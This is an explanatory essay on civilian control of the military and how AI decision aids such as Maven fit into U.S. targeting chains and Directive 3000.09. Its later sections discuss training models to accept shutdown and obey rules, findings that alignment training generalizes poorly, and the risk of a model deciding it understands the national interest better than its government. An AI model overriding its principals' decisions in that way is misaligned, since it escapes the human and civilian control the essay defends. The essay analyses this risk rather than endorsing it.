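# Civilian control theory and AI decision aids in military command chains

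## Civilian control and where AI advice enters the chain of command

Civilian control of the military means that elected leaders and their appointees, not officers, have the final say on military policy and the use of force. Democracies apply it through a chain of command, which carries lawful orders from the head of government to the unit that acts. Since 2017 the U.S. armed forces have introduced artificial intelligence (AI) software into the work of that chain. Much of this software consists of AI decision aids, which detect, rank, predict or propose but leave the decision to a person. These aids have advisory status, meaning that they may recommend but have no authority to order or act. Officers have a similar relationship with the politicians who direct them, and scholars have studied how that arrangement works and fails since the 1950s.

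### Why a state restrains the experts it arms

A force able to defeat a country's enemies could also impose its will on the country. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, calls this the civil-military "problematique." A state wants a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask and obedient enough to do only what they authorize. A coup is the most familiar danger, but *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) cites others from Feaver's list. A military can also drain a society of resources, pull it into wars its citizens do not want, or resist direction and pursue its own interests.

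In 1651, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that whoever has sovereign power remains the supreme general, no matter whom he appoints to lead the army (Mattox 2025, *The Philosophical Foundations of the Civil-Military Relationship*). Hobbes did not require the sovereign to be elected. The framers of the U.S. Constitution, who had lived under British troops, went further and split authority over the forces (Rosa Brooks 2025, *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*). An elected president commands them, while Congress declares war, raises them and makes the rules that govern them.

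In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), an article in a National Defense University reader for senior officers, Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn argue that civilians hold authority because voters choose them and can remove them. Civilians don't need to know more about war than officers do, and they keep their authority even when they make bad decisions: "They have a right to be wrong." Voters delegate government to politicians, who delegate the use of force to officers. If officers could overrule politicians because they knew more, voters could no longer change military policy by changing the government.

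Suppose a president wants to keep an aircraft carrier group off a coast indefinitely to strengthen diplomacy. Naval officers must explain the logistics and how the deployment would affect later operations. The president may then order it anyway, and the officers carry out the order. Feaver and Kohn add that advisers must present viable options that fit the president's aims, including options they dislike, if only so that the president can see the difficulties. The president's right to be wrong covers unwise orders but not illegal ones, for which American officers have separate guidance.

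The American public does not firmly support the principle that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong. Krebs, Ralston and Rapport found in *No Right to Be Wrong* that Americans defer heavily to the military's judgment on when to use force and do not mind senior officers intervening in public policy debates. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) still calls the right to be wrong the principal norm for democracies, but acknowledges that it strains military professionalism.

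Civilian control requires more than formal authority. The political scientist Lindsay Cohn, whom Blankshain quotes, names three conditions: civilians must have the institutions and authority to issue orders, they must be free of undue influence while forming them, and officers must obey. Undue influence is the hardest violation to detect. Kohn has observed that officers can frame the alternatives, tailor their advice or predict nasty consequences without breaking any law. An AI decision aid also frames alternatives when it places one option at the top of a screen. This comparison is an inference, but it suggests that machine advice affects control while people are still forming an order.

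### From the president to the combatant commander

Federal law sets the American chain of command in the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands*. Unless the president directs otherwise, the chain runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the commander of a combatant command. (Since September 2025, the secretary has also used the title secretary of war.) A combatant command is a headquarters with a broad, continuing mission and forces from several services. Central Command, for example, directs American operations in the Middle East. Its commander is a four-star officer whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The commander may employ the assigned forces, set the chain of command among the command's units and delegate command functions to subordinates, so authority over a single strike can rest with someone far below the president.

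The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is not in this line. The chairman heads an advisory body of service chiefs and has no command authority, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. After the Second World War, President Harry Truman and others wanted the services to work together more closely, but critics feared that a unified military would grow strong enough to threaten civilian control. The compromise was a body that could only advise. The president may send communications through the chairman, and the secretary may ask the chairman to oversee the combatant commands, but neither arrangement gives the chairman the power to command.

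Congress keeps the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a powerful adviser, out of the chain of command by stating in law what the office may not do. Advisory status for software looks much the same on paper. This comparison is an inference, and it has limits, because a president can question a chairman about the reasons for a recommendation or dismiss the chairman, as Donald Trump did in early 2025.

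People disagree about how far down the chain of command civilians should intervene. Many officers expect politicians to set the goal and leave the fighting to the military. Feaver and Kohn reply that civilian leaders decide where the line between civilian and military business lies at any given time, and that the president and the defense secretary may micromanage if they think it necessary. On that view, a defense secretary could properly decide even how many options a targeting program must display.

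### One target, from sensor to assessment

Targeting means choosing targets, prioritizing them and matching a response to each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into a six-phase cycle that begins with guidance from the joint force commander, who sets priorities, lists the actions units may take against targets, and decides who may validate targets and approve the target list. Civilian direction enters here because the president and the secretary of defense control strategy and the rules of engagement, which govern when and how units may use force. Some details may have changed since 2018. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine to give AI a larger role, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian news item.

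Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse. The video goes into Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, built by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A computer-vision model picks out the launcher and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

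This step is appealing because there is so much imagery. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures. That volume also leaves a gap in human review, because an analyst can reject a false label but may never see a launcher that the model missed.

The next step is nomination, in which a component of the force, such as its air or land headquarters, proposes the launcher for the target list and explains how it relates to the commander's objectives. Intelligence staff keep a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. Maven can generate candidates by cross-referencing intelligence sources, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), but errors in those sources carry over into its results. An outdated database entry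 apparently put a school at Minab, Iran, among the American targets in 2026.

Staff then rank the nominations, and the commander, or an officer delegated the task, approves the prioritized list. Software can also do some of the ranking. Drawing on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Saying "AI"* that Israel's Lavender database gives people risk scores based on phone, messaging and social media data and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action.

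A specialist called a weaponeer matches the launcher with a munition. Maven can propose and rank the aircraft or other assets available for the strike, and a user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. This role, too, is only advisory, and the commander makes the decision.

The request to strike then goes up the chain of command for approval. Probasco, who watched the 18th Airborne Corps develop the system, describes Maven's part in this step as workflow support and calls Maven as a whole a decision-support system (*Building the Tech Coalition*, 2024). When Defense One described the process in March 2026, Pentagon policy still required people to select every target. Once approved, a unit carries out the strike. Analysts, helped by software, then use new sensor data to judge the damage, and the commander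 decides whether to strike again.

A launcher can drive away, so it may never go through the full sequence. Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine separates deliberate targeting, which schedules action against known targets, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. Dynamic targeting requires the same kinds of judgment in less time.

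Accounts differ on how much the newest component, the large language model, shapes the advice. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, described Anthropic's Claude as an interface that helps other modules work together and does not recommend targets. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, said language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. If Batir is right, the software helps develop options as well as find facts.

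Commanders have always worked with advisers, and most of the people in this process only advise. A decision aid changes the order in which the advice arrives. The weaponeer and the lawyer may be examining a target that software found and a strike option that it ranked first, so their judgment no longer starts independently of the software's output.

### Decision aids and autonomous weapons

A decision aid makes recommendations but does not act on them. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, reproduced by FAS, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets without further human input once a person activates it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on such weapons notes that diplomats have no agreed definition, so other governments may draw the line elsewhere. The same image-recognition model could serve in either kind of system,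 but in a decision aid, a person must act on its output before a weapon is used.

Wood and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons and decision aids raise different concerns. With an autonomous weapon, the main concern is reliability: whether it will hit what its operators intended. A decision aid can make the same mistakes, and it also lets people offload the judgment about who might live or die. Even when a person formally makes the whole decision, the way a screen presents a recommendation can dispose that person to accept it. Keeping a human in the process therefore establishes who has authority, but it doesn't determine how much thought that person gives to using it.

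Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone," according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A change of policy would be enough to remove the human step for those weapons.

### Civilian control and human control

In a strike of this kind, civilians direct officers who rely on AI, and people also direct the AI itself. The first relationship involves civilian control, the authority of elected leaders over the military, while the second involves human control, the authority of any person, military or civilian, over a machine.

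Civilian control and human control over the machine can each fail without the other. Suppose the president has forbidden strikes near the port where the launcher stands. A commander who thinks the president is mistaken has analysts check the software's output for an hour, takes legal advice on the risk to civilians, and orders the strike. People have full control over the machine, but civilian control has failed. Now suppose the president has authorized the strike, and the officer with authority to approve it does so without looking at the evidence. The military is doing what civilians asked, but nobody really controls the software's recommendation.

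Civilians may also choose to reduce human control. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive on autonomy in weapons and required a review every year after that. One aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In both cases, civilian leaders were directing the military. People may object to greater autonomy on legal or safety grounds, but an officer who blocked a lawful order to adopt it would breach civilian control.

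Other civilians want to preserve human control over the use of force. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concern about any revision that would curtail the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgment over force. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal decisions under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The House version left more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Elected politicians thus disagree about how much human control to require, and the Constitution gives both Congress and the president a role in deciding.

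The two kinds of control still depend on each other. A president's order takes effect through officers who can understand it and act on it. If those officers cannot tell why a system ranks one target above another, or have no practical way to stop it, they may be unable to carry out a political restriction they intend to obey. This is an inference from how the chain works, and it gives civilians a reason to care about the quality of human review. Civilians may also need such review for the AI advice they receive themselves. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) argues that AI systems are beginning to influence states' decisions on whether and when to go to war.

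The main theories of civilian control deal with politicians and officers and do not consider machine advisers. Samuel Huntington asked what kind of officer corps could be powerful without becoming a political danger. Morris Janowitz asked how a military could keep in step with the society it protects. Peter Feaver asked how civilians can get their wishes carried out by officers who know more than they do. Eliot Cohen asked whether wartime leaders such as Lincoln and Churchill were right to involve themselves in military detail.

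Few authors have applied these questions to AI. An article in Military Strategy Magazine suggested that AI-enhanced analytics may alter what Cohen called the "unequal dialogue" between policymakers and military professionals, and War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations* predicted serious new strains between civilian and military leaders. Both are about civilians and officers. Applying the same theories to a person supervising a machine extends them beyond the cases their authors wrote about.

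## Huntington and Janowitz on control through professional character

After the Second World War, the United States tried to strengthen civilian control mainly through administrative and political arrangements, such as the law that limits the Joint Chiefs of Staff to an advisory role. Samuel Huntington and Morris Janowitz instead asked what sort of professional officer would accept civilian authority. Larson (1974) compared their answers in *Military professionalism and civil control*. Huntington, a political scientist, wanted a politically neutral officer corps that stood apart from society, while Janowitz, a sociologist, wanted one that understood politics and belonged to the society it protected.

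### Huntington's exchange of autonomy for neutrality

In a 1956 article, *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, Huntington argued that the Constitution's provisions had come to obstruct the civilian control its framers wanted. Divided civilian authority gives officers latitude. Blankshain cites Mackubin Owens, who found that when Congress and the president disagree, the military tends to side with whichever favors its own views, though it never directly disobeys the president.

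Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) begins by defining a profession by its expertise, responsibility and "corporateness." An NDU Press article (2017) on the profession of arms explains that he used these criteria to class officers with clergy, doctors and lawyers. An officer's expertise is the management of violence, which means directing an organization that fights. Huntington left enlisted personnel out of the profession. Responsibility means that officers owe their skill to a client, the state. Corporateness is their sense of belonging to a single body, which sets its own entry standards and enforces its own ethic.

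Huntington argued that professionalism makes officers politically neutral. Before the French Revolution, officers were either mercenaries who followed a paymaster or nobles who followed a king, even into exile. Modern officers have a full-time job that takes years to learn. The more this job absorbs them, he reasoned, the less they care about policies that don't affect it, and the readier they are to leave politics to politicians. He expected a professional officer corps to be "politically sterile and neutral" and to serve any civilian group that held legitimate authority.

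Neutrality supports obedience because officers without a political program have no competing agenda to pursue against the government's. Huntington wrote that an officer who receives a legal order from an authorized superior "obeys instantly," and that an officer should be judged by how promptly and efficiently he carries out a policy, whatever its merits. Maurer (2025), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, treats this as a founding premise of a theory that most scholars of the subject and most officers accept.

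Huntington called the resulting arrangement objective control. Civilians decide policy and grand strategy and leave operations and tactics to the officers, who stay out of politics in return. Its appeal is that a state does not have to weaken its military to be safe from it. The same autonomy that makes officers better at fighting is supposed to make them less political. Officers must still tell the government what military security requires, advise it on the military consequences of its choices, and carry out its decisions even when these run "violently counter" to their own military judgment.

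Huntington held that professional standards justify disobedience in one case, when a politician orders something militarily absurd and the matter has no political side. Risa Brooks, a political scientist at Marquette University, quotes the passage in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020). This exception conflicts with the principle that civilians have a right to be wrong. Suppose a defense secretary lawfully orders commanders to use a targeting program that they consider unreliable. Under that principle, the commanders may object but must then comply. Under Huntington's exception, they could refuse if the choice of software were purely military. It rarely would be, since a targeting error can kill civilians and damage an alliance.

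Subjective control is the opposite: civilians secure obedience by binding the military to a particular ruler, party or class. The nobleman who followed his king into exile was loyal in this way, but a lawful new government could not have relied on him. Huntington thought subjective control also produced worse armies, because it made officers defer to civilians on military questions.

Some of the book's other claims have not held up. Huntington held that a liberal America could not build the forces it needed against the Soviet Union unless it became more conservative and gave its officers autonomy in military matters. Classics of Strategy's review, *Book: The Soldier and the State*, relays Feaver's finding that American society instead grew more individualistic during the Cold War and civilians regularly intruded into military business, yet the United States prevailed. Huntington also traced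 American military professionalism to the army's isolation after the Civil War. But the historian John Gates found in the army's own reports for 1867 to 1897 that between 17 and 44 percent of officers present for duty in its established commands were serving in the Department of the East or its equivalent, the most settled part of the country.

These failures have done little to reduce Huntington's influence on officers. Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the Army War College, wrote that soldiers have grown up on Huntington's logic since they were lieutenants. Jordan Beavis notes for the Australian Army Research Centre that Australia's chief of army called Huntington's theories "foundational" in 2024.

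### Janowitz on overlapping spheres

Janowitz thought technology was erasing the line between soldiers and civilians on which objective control depends. In March 1960, shortly before *The Professional Soldier* came out, Air & Space Forces Magazine printed an extract from his work under the title *Military Mission*. He wrote that nuclear weapons expose civilians and soldiers to similar danger, and that complicated equipment needs technicians with civilian training. Deterrence, which means preventing a war by being visibly ready to fight it, draws officers into political and economic questions, while politicians turn to officers for advice on what new weapons mean for strategy. Janowitz described all of this as "civilianizing" the military and counted automation among the causes.

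Janowitz also thought the process had a limit. No military can plan on winning with its first exchange of fire, so it needs people who will accept orders and keep fighting afterward. For that reason, he expected officers to continue admiring the strategic commander more than the engineer.

An officer who advises on deterrence is already taking part in politics, so a rule against politics can't restrain that officer. Janowitz looked instead to education and to a code he called "military honor." He thought officers should stay out of party politics but accepted that they would have other political roles, some of them proper. Ties to civilian society matter because they keep officers' values close to the public's. Huntington wanted American society to become more like its military, whereas Janowitz wanted the military to change along with society.

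*The Military Profession, Professional Mastery and Military Thinking*, an Australian Army Research Centre essay on Janowitz, reports that the senior officers he found most adaptable often had unusual careers that included time at universities, in international posts or outside their specialty. Janowitz sorted officers into heroic leaders, military managers and military technologists, and held that a force needs a balance of the three that varies with rank.

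Janowitz and Huntington disagreed about what an officer needs to know. Nielsen and Liebert (2021), in *The Continuing Relevance of Morris Janowitz's The Professional Soldier*, contrast Huntington's expert in organized violence with Janowitz's officer, who must also understand the political and social effects of military power on international security. Nielsen and Liebert, who teach at West Point, prefer Janowitz as a guide to educating officers because people ultimately judge a war by its political results. If a missile launcher were parked near a port, both officers would consider how to destroy it efficiently, but Janowitz's would also want to know whose ships were in the harbor.

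General Matthew Ridgway's career shows both the appeal and the weakness of this view. In the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur wanted total victory. Ridgway, who succeeded him, fought for limited objectives that helped hold American alliances together, and Janowitz preferred Ridgway's approach. But a few years later, Ridgway campaigned at length against President Dwight Eisenhower's strategy of massive retaliation, which relied on the threat of nuclear attack. An article in War on the Rocks, also by Brooks, recalls the episode as a warning, since Ridgway understood how force serves political ends and still worked against the policy of the president he served.

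### When professionalism pushes officers into politics

The British political scientist Samuel Finer attacked Huntington more directly in *The Man on Horseback* (1962). The officer corps of Germany and Japan were highly professional, and both intervened in politics. If Huntington's defenders reply that these officers were not fully professional, the theory becomes circular, because any officer who intervenes stops counting as a professional. Finer defined intervention broadly, as the armed forces imposing their own policies or people on the recognized civilian authorities. Officers can do this by refusing to act as well as by staging a coup.

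Finer argued that professionalism itself can give officers motives to intervene in politics. Officers who see themselves as servants of the state may come to distinguish the state from the government of the day. In 1952, after President Truman had dismissed him, MacArthur condemned the idea that the armed forces owe their first loyalty to whoever temporarily holds executive power rather than to the country and its Constitution. Finer thought MacArthur's own view was the dangerous one. Once officers separate the nation from its government, they begin to form their own idea of the national interest and can easily go on to impose it.

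Expertise provides another motive, which Finer called "military syndicalism." Officers may believe that only they are competent to decide the size, recruitment and equipment of the forces, even though civilians also have to decide these matters. A further motive is professional soldiers' dislike of police work. In 1914, British cavalry officers at the Curragh camp in Ireland balked at acting against Ulster unionists, and Finer counted their protest as the only serious clash between soldiers and government in recent British history. Maurer sees the same strain in 2020, when senior American civilians pressed military leaders to consider using active-duty troops against protesters.

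Finer concluded that officers must also believe in civil supremacy, his term for civilian control. An officer corps can be highly skilled without this belief, so the state has to teach it separately.

Brooks found related problems among officers who do believe in it. In her account, Huntington's norms can encourage political behavior, because officers who think of themselves as apolitical by definition may not notice when they act politically. For example, a general who resigns in protest over a decision can turn the public against it and so limit what the president can do. In surveys from the late 1990s, 28 percent of veterans who had served at high levels thought resignation was an appropriate response to an unwise order. By 2013, 63 percent did, and 23 percent favored resisting the order even at the risk of a court-martial.

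Brooks also distinguishes civilian authority from civilian control. Officers can obey every order while civilians lose the ability to direct a war toward their goals. One cause is a mismatch in how the two sides think, which General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described in 2015. Officers learn to start from a clear objective, draw up high-, medium- and low-risk plans, and choose the middle one. Elected officials want to see the options first and work back to an objective. Officers who expect Huntington's division of labor may see the officials' approach as incompetence. Planning software could worsen the mismatch if it cannot rank courses of action until someone enters an objective.

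Civilians can also adopt Huntington's model and stop monitoring the military. Brooks argues that Donald Trump did so in his first term, when he gave commanders wide authority over strikes and raids and said he was letting them do their job. In October 2017, the American command in Afghanistan began withholding figures on the performance and casualties of Afghan forces. In 2019, it stopped assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled in each district. Nobody had disobeyed the president, but the public had less information to judge whether the war was going as he wanted.

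Her last objection concerns strategy, which belongs to neither the civilian nor the military sphere alone. General Stanley McChrystal, who asked President Barack Obama for more troops in Afghanistan in 2009, later said the war was the civilians' responsibility and that he had needed the troops as a "technician." An officer who thinks this way can give sound advice about an operation without taking responsibility for whether it is worth conducting.

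Brooks can't show how much of this behavior comes from Huntington. She grants that all institutions resent outside interference and that militaries would seek autonomy anyway. She claims that his norms make ordinary civilian oversight look like a violation of the proper order.

### Prediction for machines, judgment for people

A division of labor much like Huntington's appears in writing about military AI. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that as machine learning makes prediction cheaper, human judgment becomes more valuable. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a launcher. Judgment means deciding what matters, including which outcomes to seek and what losses to accept.

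Lindsay explains the economics in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). A new technology can substitute for something people already use, but it also raises demand for its complements, as cheaper bread sells more butter and jam. Lindsay writes that public debate about military AI tends to treat the machine as a substitute soldier and miss the complements. He also doubts that war offers what commercial AI depends on, such as plentiful data and repeated chances to learn, because wars are rare and confusing.

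At first sight, Huntington's model fits this scheme easily. The machine would have autonomy in prediction, its own sphere, but no role in judgment, which belongs to people. Goldfarb and Lindsay did not present their argument as a version of objective control, so applying Huntington's model to it is an inference. The model works reasonably well for the step where software labels the launcher and an analyst checks the label.

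Ranking is harder. Suppose a program scores each target by multiplying the probability that the identification is right by the target's military value, then subtracting a penalty for expected civilian deaths:

score = (probability × military value) − (weight × expected civilian deaths)

The figures below are invented, but they show how the order of the list can change.

| Target | Probability | Military value | Expected civilian deaths | Score if weight is 1 | Score if weight is 2 |
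|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher beside a warehouse | 0.9 | 10 | 3 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Radar in an open field | 0.9 | 6 | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The launcher ranks first if civilian deaths are given a weight of 1, and the radar ranks first if the weight is 2, even though the predictions are the same. Leaving civilian deaths out of the formula is also a judgment, because it sets their weight to zero. A program that learned its ranking from commanders' past choices would have no visible weight, but it would reproduce whatever weight those commanders had applied.

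Even a system that only flags people or objects needs a cutoff, and the right cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly flagging someone is nine times as bad as missing a real target, the system should flag only when the probability that the target is real is above 90 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff falls to 50 percent. An engineer who picks a number because it performs well in testing has made a choice about acceptable error that may belong to a commander or a cabinet member.

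Huntington anticipated a version of this problem among human commanders. He wrote that a commander who makes a decision on military grounds and then discovers that it has political implications should let political leaders decide. This works only if the commander notices those implications. A ranked list does not show which parts of the ranking rest on predictions and which on value judgments, so a person who approves the top item may never learn that it raised a policy question for political leaders. To preserve this division of responsibility, someone with authority would have to set the weights and cutoffs openly before the software ranked anything.

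### What an AI lacks as a professional

An AI decision aid has something like expertise, the first of Huntington's marks of a profession, because it can be very good at a specialized task. It lacks the other two, responsibility and corporateness, and objective control depends on them.

Huntington's exchange works because officers want promotion and the freedom to do their job, which civilians can grant. A decision aid gains nothing from autonomy, so civilians cannot bargain with it. Officers also receive commissions that express "special trust and confidence" in them, and they swear an oath to support the Constitution, which gives them a loyalty beyond their immediate superior. Software has sworn no oath, though its code or training may restrict what it does.

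Because officers share a corporate identity, their peers watch them and can shame them or end their careers. Separate copies of a program do not form a professional body of this kind. Developers, testers and commanders set the standards for admitting the program to service and removing it.

The law holds officers accountable as individuals. Maurer points out that American officers are subject to a separate criminal code, which makes it an offense to willfully disobey a superior commissioned officer. Nobody can court-martial a targeting program, so if it recommends an unlawful strike, the legal questions concern the people who approved the attack or put the program into use.

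Some of these absences are an advantage. A targeting program has no budget to defend and no regiment to save, so it lacks the institutional motives that worried Finer. But the officers who run it and the company that sells it may have such motives, and they can influence how it ranks options. Even when no one has such a motive, errors in the program's data or weights can produce results that the president would reject. Civilians therefore can't rely on professional character to keep software within its role. They need limits on what it can do and on what people may do with its output.

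### Model training and the making of an officer

Janowitz's answer has a closer counterpart in AI. Military schools and varied postings teach an officer values that should hold in situations no regulation covers. Developers try to do something similar when they train large language models on written principles, examples and feedback. The parallel is an inference, and it does not extend to a computer-vision model that only learns to match images to labels.

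In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far such training carries over. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and misbehavior fell to about zero on a test that placed the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act and why. Training models directly on cases resembling the test improved their scores on that test but not their results on separate audits.

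The pattern fits Janowitz's view that a broad education prepared officers better for the unexpected than narrow specialization did. But later, in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found a method that transferred well to a particular test, while Lindsey was describing the usual result. A military adviser has to be reliable in crises its trainers did not foresee, where poor generalization would do the most harm.

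Microsoft has tried to write down an ethic of subordination for its own AI models. In September 2026, it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This resembles Huntington's duty to carry out decisions against one's own judgment, but Microsoft would instill it through training, as Janowitz would have instilled restraint through education. The company had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

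The comparison with officers fails in several ways. Officers vote, raise families among civilians and retire into civilian life, so they have a stake in what the public thinks of them. A language model learns from text that the public wrote, but it has no place in society to lose. A thousand officers with different postings behind them will not all make the same mistake, whereas a thousand copies of one model may. A promotion board can also review twenty years of an officer's conduct under varied commanders, while a new model may enter service after a few months of tests.

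Microsoft's draft puts human control first, but this does not secure civilian control, because a perfectly obedient model would help an officer evade the president's policy as readily as carry it out. Finer's point that military skill does not include deference to elected government also applies to a model's deference to its user. A developer could train a model to put the president's restrictions above a commander's request, but the model would then need information about what the restrictions were and whether the commander had authority to change them. Training it to reason about the purpose of its rules brings back a different risk from Finer's book, that a servant will decide it understands the nation's interest better than the government does.

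### A smaller sphere of military expertise

AI may also change the officers. In her 2018 War on the Rocks article, Brooks argued that it could shrink what counts as distinctively military expertise. Officers claim their own sphere because they know how to manage violence and civilians don't. As the armed forces come to depend on commercial technology firms, civilian engineers will hold more of that knowledge, and some of it will be built into their machines.

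Officers could also have less commanding to do. Brooks imagined the commander of a carrier strike group telling an AI system simply to "protect the carrier." An order like that would bypass the subordinate commanders who now coordinate the ship's defense, and younger officers would lose some of the practice through which they learn to command.

Brooks expected parts of the military to resist. In *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, she draws on the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who showed that professions compete for control over kinds of work. Officers who feared for their profession might delay adopting new systems or, as Ridgway did in the 1950s, campaign against the policy. Cultural differences would add to the friction, because technology companies are more tolerant than armed forces of subordinates who challenge their superiors' arguments. Brooks was forecasting and had no measurements of such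 resistance. Since then, civilians such as Hegseth have set the pace of adoption.

If the forecast is right, it undermines the basis of objective control, because civilians grant officers autonomy in return for expertise that civilians lack. Officers could partly defend their autonomy with Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that human judgment becomes more valuable as machines take over prediction. But much of that judgment concerns which risks to run and how many civilian deaths to accept, and elected leaders have at least as strong a claim to decide those questions. Officers' remaining expertise would lie in the overlap that Janowitz described, where Huntington's case for leaving them alone is weakest. They would still have a distinct role in leading people under fire, which Janowitz thought automation would never turn into an engineering job.

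## The rules that make AI advisory

An officer's code does not bind a targeting program, so governments rely on rules to keep it advisory. The United States has long written such rules for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its rules for AI are newer, and the president or the Pentagon can change most of them without Congress. The main AI rule covers weapons rather than the software that recommends targets.

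### How Congress kept the chairman an adviser

Congress created the position of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1949 and barred its holder from command. For the next 37 years, the chairman was also a weak adviser, because the Joint Chiefs gave their advice as a group. Most of them also ran a service with its own budget to protect, and staff officers revised papers until no service objected. The failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 showed how badly the services could work together. General David Jones publicly called for change in 1982, while he was still chairman, and the invasion of Grenada in 1983 showed the same problem again.

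The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff alone the principal military adviser to the president, the National Security Council and the secretary of defense. It also gave the chairman control of the Joint Staff, which had worked for the chiefs collectively. Opponents warned that this would produce a general staff on the Prussian model, so Congress kept the ban on the chairman exercising military command, even though the chairman outranks every other officer.

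Other provisions support the ban. The Joint Staff has no executive authority. Combatant commanders answer to the secretary, who can hear from them directly. A service chief who disagrees with the chairman may submit a separate opinion, which the chairman must present alongside his own. Because the ban is in a statute, a defense secretary cannot lift it by memo.

General Colin Powell, chairman from 1989 to 1993, showed how much an adviser could do within those limits. As the Cold War ended, he began planning to shrink the armed forces by about a quarter before his civilian superiors asked for a plan. In October 1992, weeks before a presidential election, he published an article in *The New York Times* arguing against limited military action in Bosnia. In 1994 the historian Kohn cited Powell's conduct as evidence that civilian control was weakening. Yet Powell had not tried to command anyone.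 His influence came from his high rank, his large staff, his place in the meetings where presidents decide, and the popularity he gained from the 1991 Gulf War. Orders and reports also passed through his office, which let him explain civilian leaders and military commanders to each other.

A decision aid can gain influence in a similar way, through access rather than popularity, though this comparison is an inference. The military uses Maven in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg decided in March to make it a program of record, which gives it stable funding. Congress foresaw that one adviser might drown out the others, so it guaranteed the service chiefs a way to dissent. Neither of the Pentagon's two main governing texts on AI, a 2023 directive and a 2026 presidential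 memorandum, requires a targeting program to show a commander that an analyst disagreed with its ranking.

### Directive 3000.09 and its limits

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ..."

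The directive calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every attack. The Congressional Research Service's primer on autonomous weapons explains that human judgment need not mean manual control of the weapon. It can mean a broader decision about how, when, where and why to use it. A commander could choose an area, a time and a type of target, then release a weapon that finds and strikes such targets without further approval. Officials sometimes describe the directive as a promise that a person will approve every attack. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts. The directive does not specify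 how much judgment is appropriate, and the Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

The directive relies mostly on review by senior officials and does not ban any class of autonomous weapon. Before the Pentagon develops an autonomous weapon, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve it, and senior officials review it again before units receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

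The directive also leaves out most software that gives advice. A drone that could find a missile launcher and attack it without further orders would need senior review. Suppose instead that a program ranks the launcher first on a list, an officer approves the strike after a ten-second look, and an aircraft drops an ordinary guided bomb. The program may influence the choice of target as much as the drone would, but the directive does not call for a review of it because it isn't a weapon.

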